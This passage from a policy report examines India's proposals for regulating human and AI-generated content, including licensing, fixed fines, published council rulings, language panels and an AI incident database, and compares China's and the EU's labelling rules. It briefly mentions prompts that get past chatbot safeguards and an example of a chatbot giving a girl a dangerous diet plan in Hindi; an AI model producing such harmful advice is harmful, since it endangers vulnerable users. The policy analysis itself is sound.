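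In the *India's Got Latent* case, Chief Justice Surya Kant wanted a regulator independent of the industry. The case concerned videos by human creators, but the argument for independence applies at least as strongly to AI companies, which know much more about their systems than any outsider does. A workable council would need some of their engineers as advisers but would not need to give them votes.

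Parliament's committee on communications and information technology recommended licensing, labelling and fines of up to 2.5 million rupees to make human and AI-driven creators more accountable, according to BuzzInContent's *Parliamentary panel seeks accountability for creators*. The recommendations appeared in its 22nd report, on curbing fake news. The committee's concern is understandable, because a false video can spread before anyone corrects it and its maker often faces no penalty.

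A fixed limit on fines would affect offenders very unevenly. A fine of 2.5 million rupees is more than Ullu spent on a typical series, so it might have deterred the service from restoring one it had promised to remove. But it is only about 0.3% of Ullu's annual revenue, and it would be negligible for a global AI company. A student who posted a fake video from a phone might never be able to pay it. A limit set as a share of revenue would work better for companies, and the criminal law already covers individuals who impersonate others to cheat people.

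Licensing is the weaker half of the plan. Outlook India's *Parliamentary Panel Recommends Licensing And Labelling For AI-Generated Content* reported that the committee wanted the government to look at licensing requirements for AI content creators. Anyone with a phone can make AI content, so officials would have to license a large part of the population or decide which creators need a license. The person behind the Tamil fake would be unlikely to apply. The committee's recommendations do not bind the government, and the one on licensing conflicts with the AI guidelines, which advise against it.

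A council that can impose fines would need an Act of Parliament to authorise it, which the streaming councils lack. Amnesty International and SFLC.in would probably object to a council appointed by a ministry, as they have objected to the Inter-Departmental Committee. A new body could at least avoid SFLC.in's complaint about secrecy by publishing its orders.

### Published decisions and readers of each language

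Publishing rulings is the easiest of the repairs and would do the most to help a small council handle a large volume of content. If the council published a ruling on one Tamil parody of a politician, explaining why the average viewer would recognise the joke, moderators at every platform could apply its reasoning to similar videos. The council would not need to hear a hundred more appeals. The DPCGC had published only one order by March 2024, so its members' moderators and raters have had very little to follow.

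The AI guidelines only partly support openness. Companies would publish transparency reports about the risks of their systems in India, but could give anything sensitive or proprietary to regulators in confidence. The Tech Policy Press article argues that reporting on harm should be mandatory and public. Some confidentiality is justified, since a full list of the questions that get past a chatbot's safeguards would help people misuse the chatbot, and a council should never publish the name of the girl in the Hindi example. Neither concern applies to the reasoning in an order or the number of complaints in each language.

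The guidelines also call for a national database of AI incidents, separate from the complaint channels, to which companies could report failures without the threat of penalties. This could capture cases that no user recognised as harmful, such as a fault that the company's own engineers found in Hindi answers about dieting. Companies would be more candid without the risk of a penalty, but they could also use a report to ask for leniency, so the law would have to make clear that reporting a fault does not excuse leaving it in place.

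Panels by language have less support than the other repairs. The guidelines call for complaint channels in several languages but not for people who can hear an appeal in them. Three-member panels for each of the 22 scheduled languages would need 66 members, while the DPCGC's board has seven. Many panels would have no cases for months, while the Hindi panel could not keep up. It would make more sense for the two streaming councils, the platforms and the AI companies to share a list of independent readers and call on two or three when a case needs them. Each case would then have at least one decision-maker who understood the original words, at much lower cost than 22 permanent panels.

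### Labels in China and the European Union

China and the European Union have both focused on telling people what AI made. China's labelling rules, which took effect in September 2025, require visible labels and hidden file markers on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Platforms must look for the markers and tell viewers whether a post is, may be or is suspected to be AI-generated.

The third category would suit the Tamil video. A platform unsure about it could attach a warning within minutes and leave it up, whereas an Indian platform that receives the candidate's complaint has two hours to act or risk its safe harbour. A wrong warning would hurt a genuine video, but less than removal would. China enforces its labels within a system of state censorship, so its record is a poor guide to how well the same rule would protect speech in India.

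The European Union's AI Act requires clear labels on deepfakes and on AI-generated text published on matters of public interest. The Indian definition does not cover such text. A company must also tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) gave 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. Telling the girl in the Hindi example that a machine wrote her diet plan would not make it less dangerous, and she probably knew already.

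Independent experts drew up the accompanying code of practice, which explains how to meet the duties (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). The code is voluntary, but companies must meet the duties whether or not they follow it. The law firm Jones Day still expects regulators and companies to treat the code as an important reference point (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026).

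The law that Vaishnaw has promised could add duties to the Act itself, such as running a complaints desk, submitting to audits and publishing the results. Companies, language experts and child-safety groups could then write the code on how to carry them out. For streaming, India issued a binding code first, with no clear basis for it in the Act.
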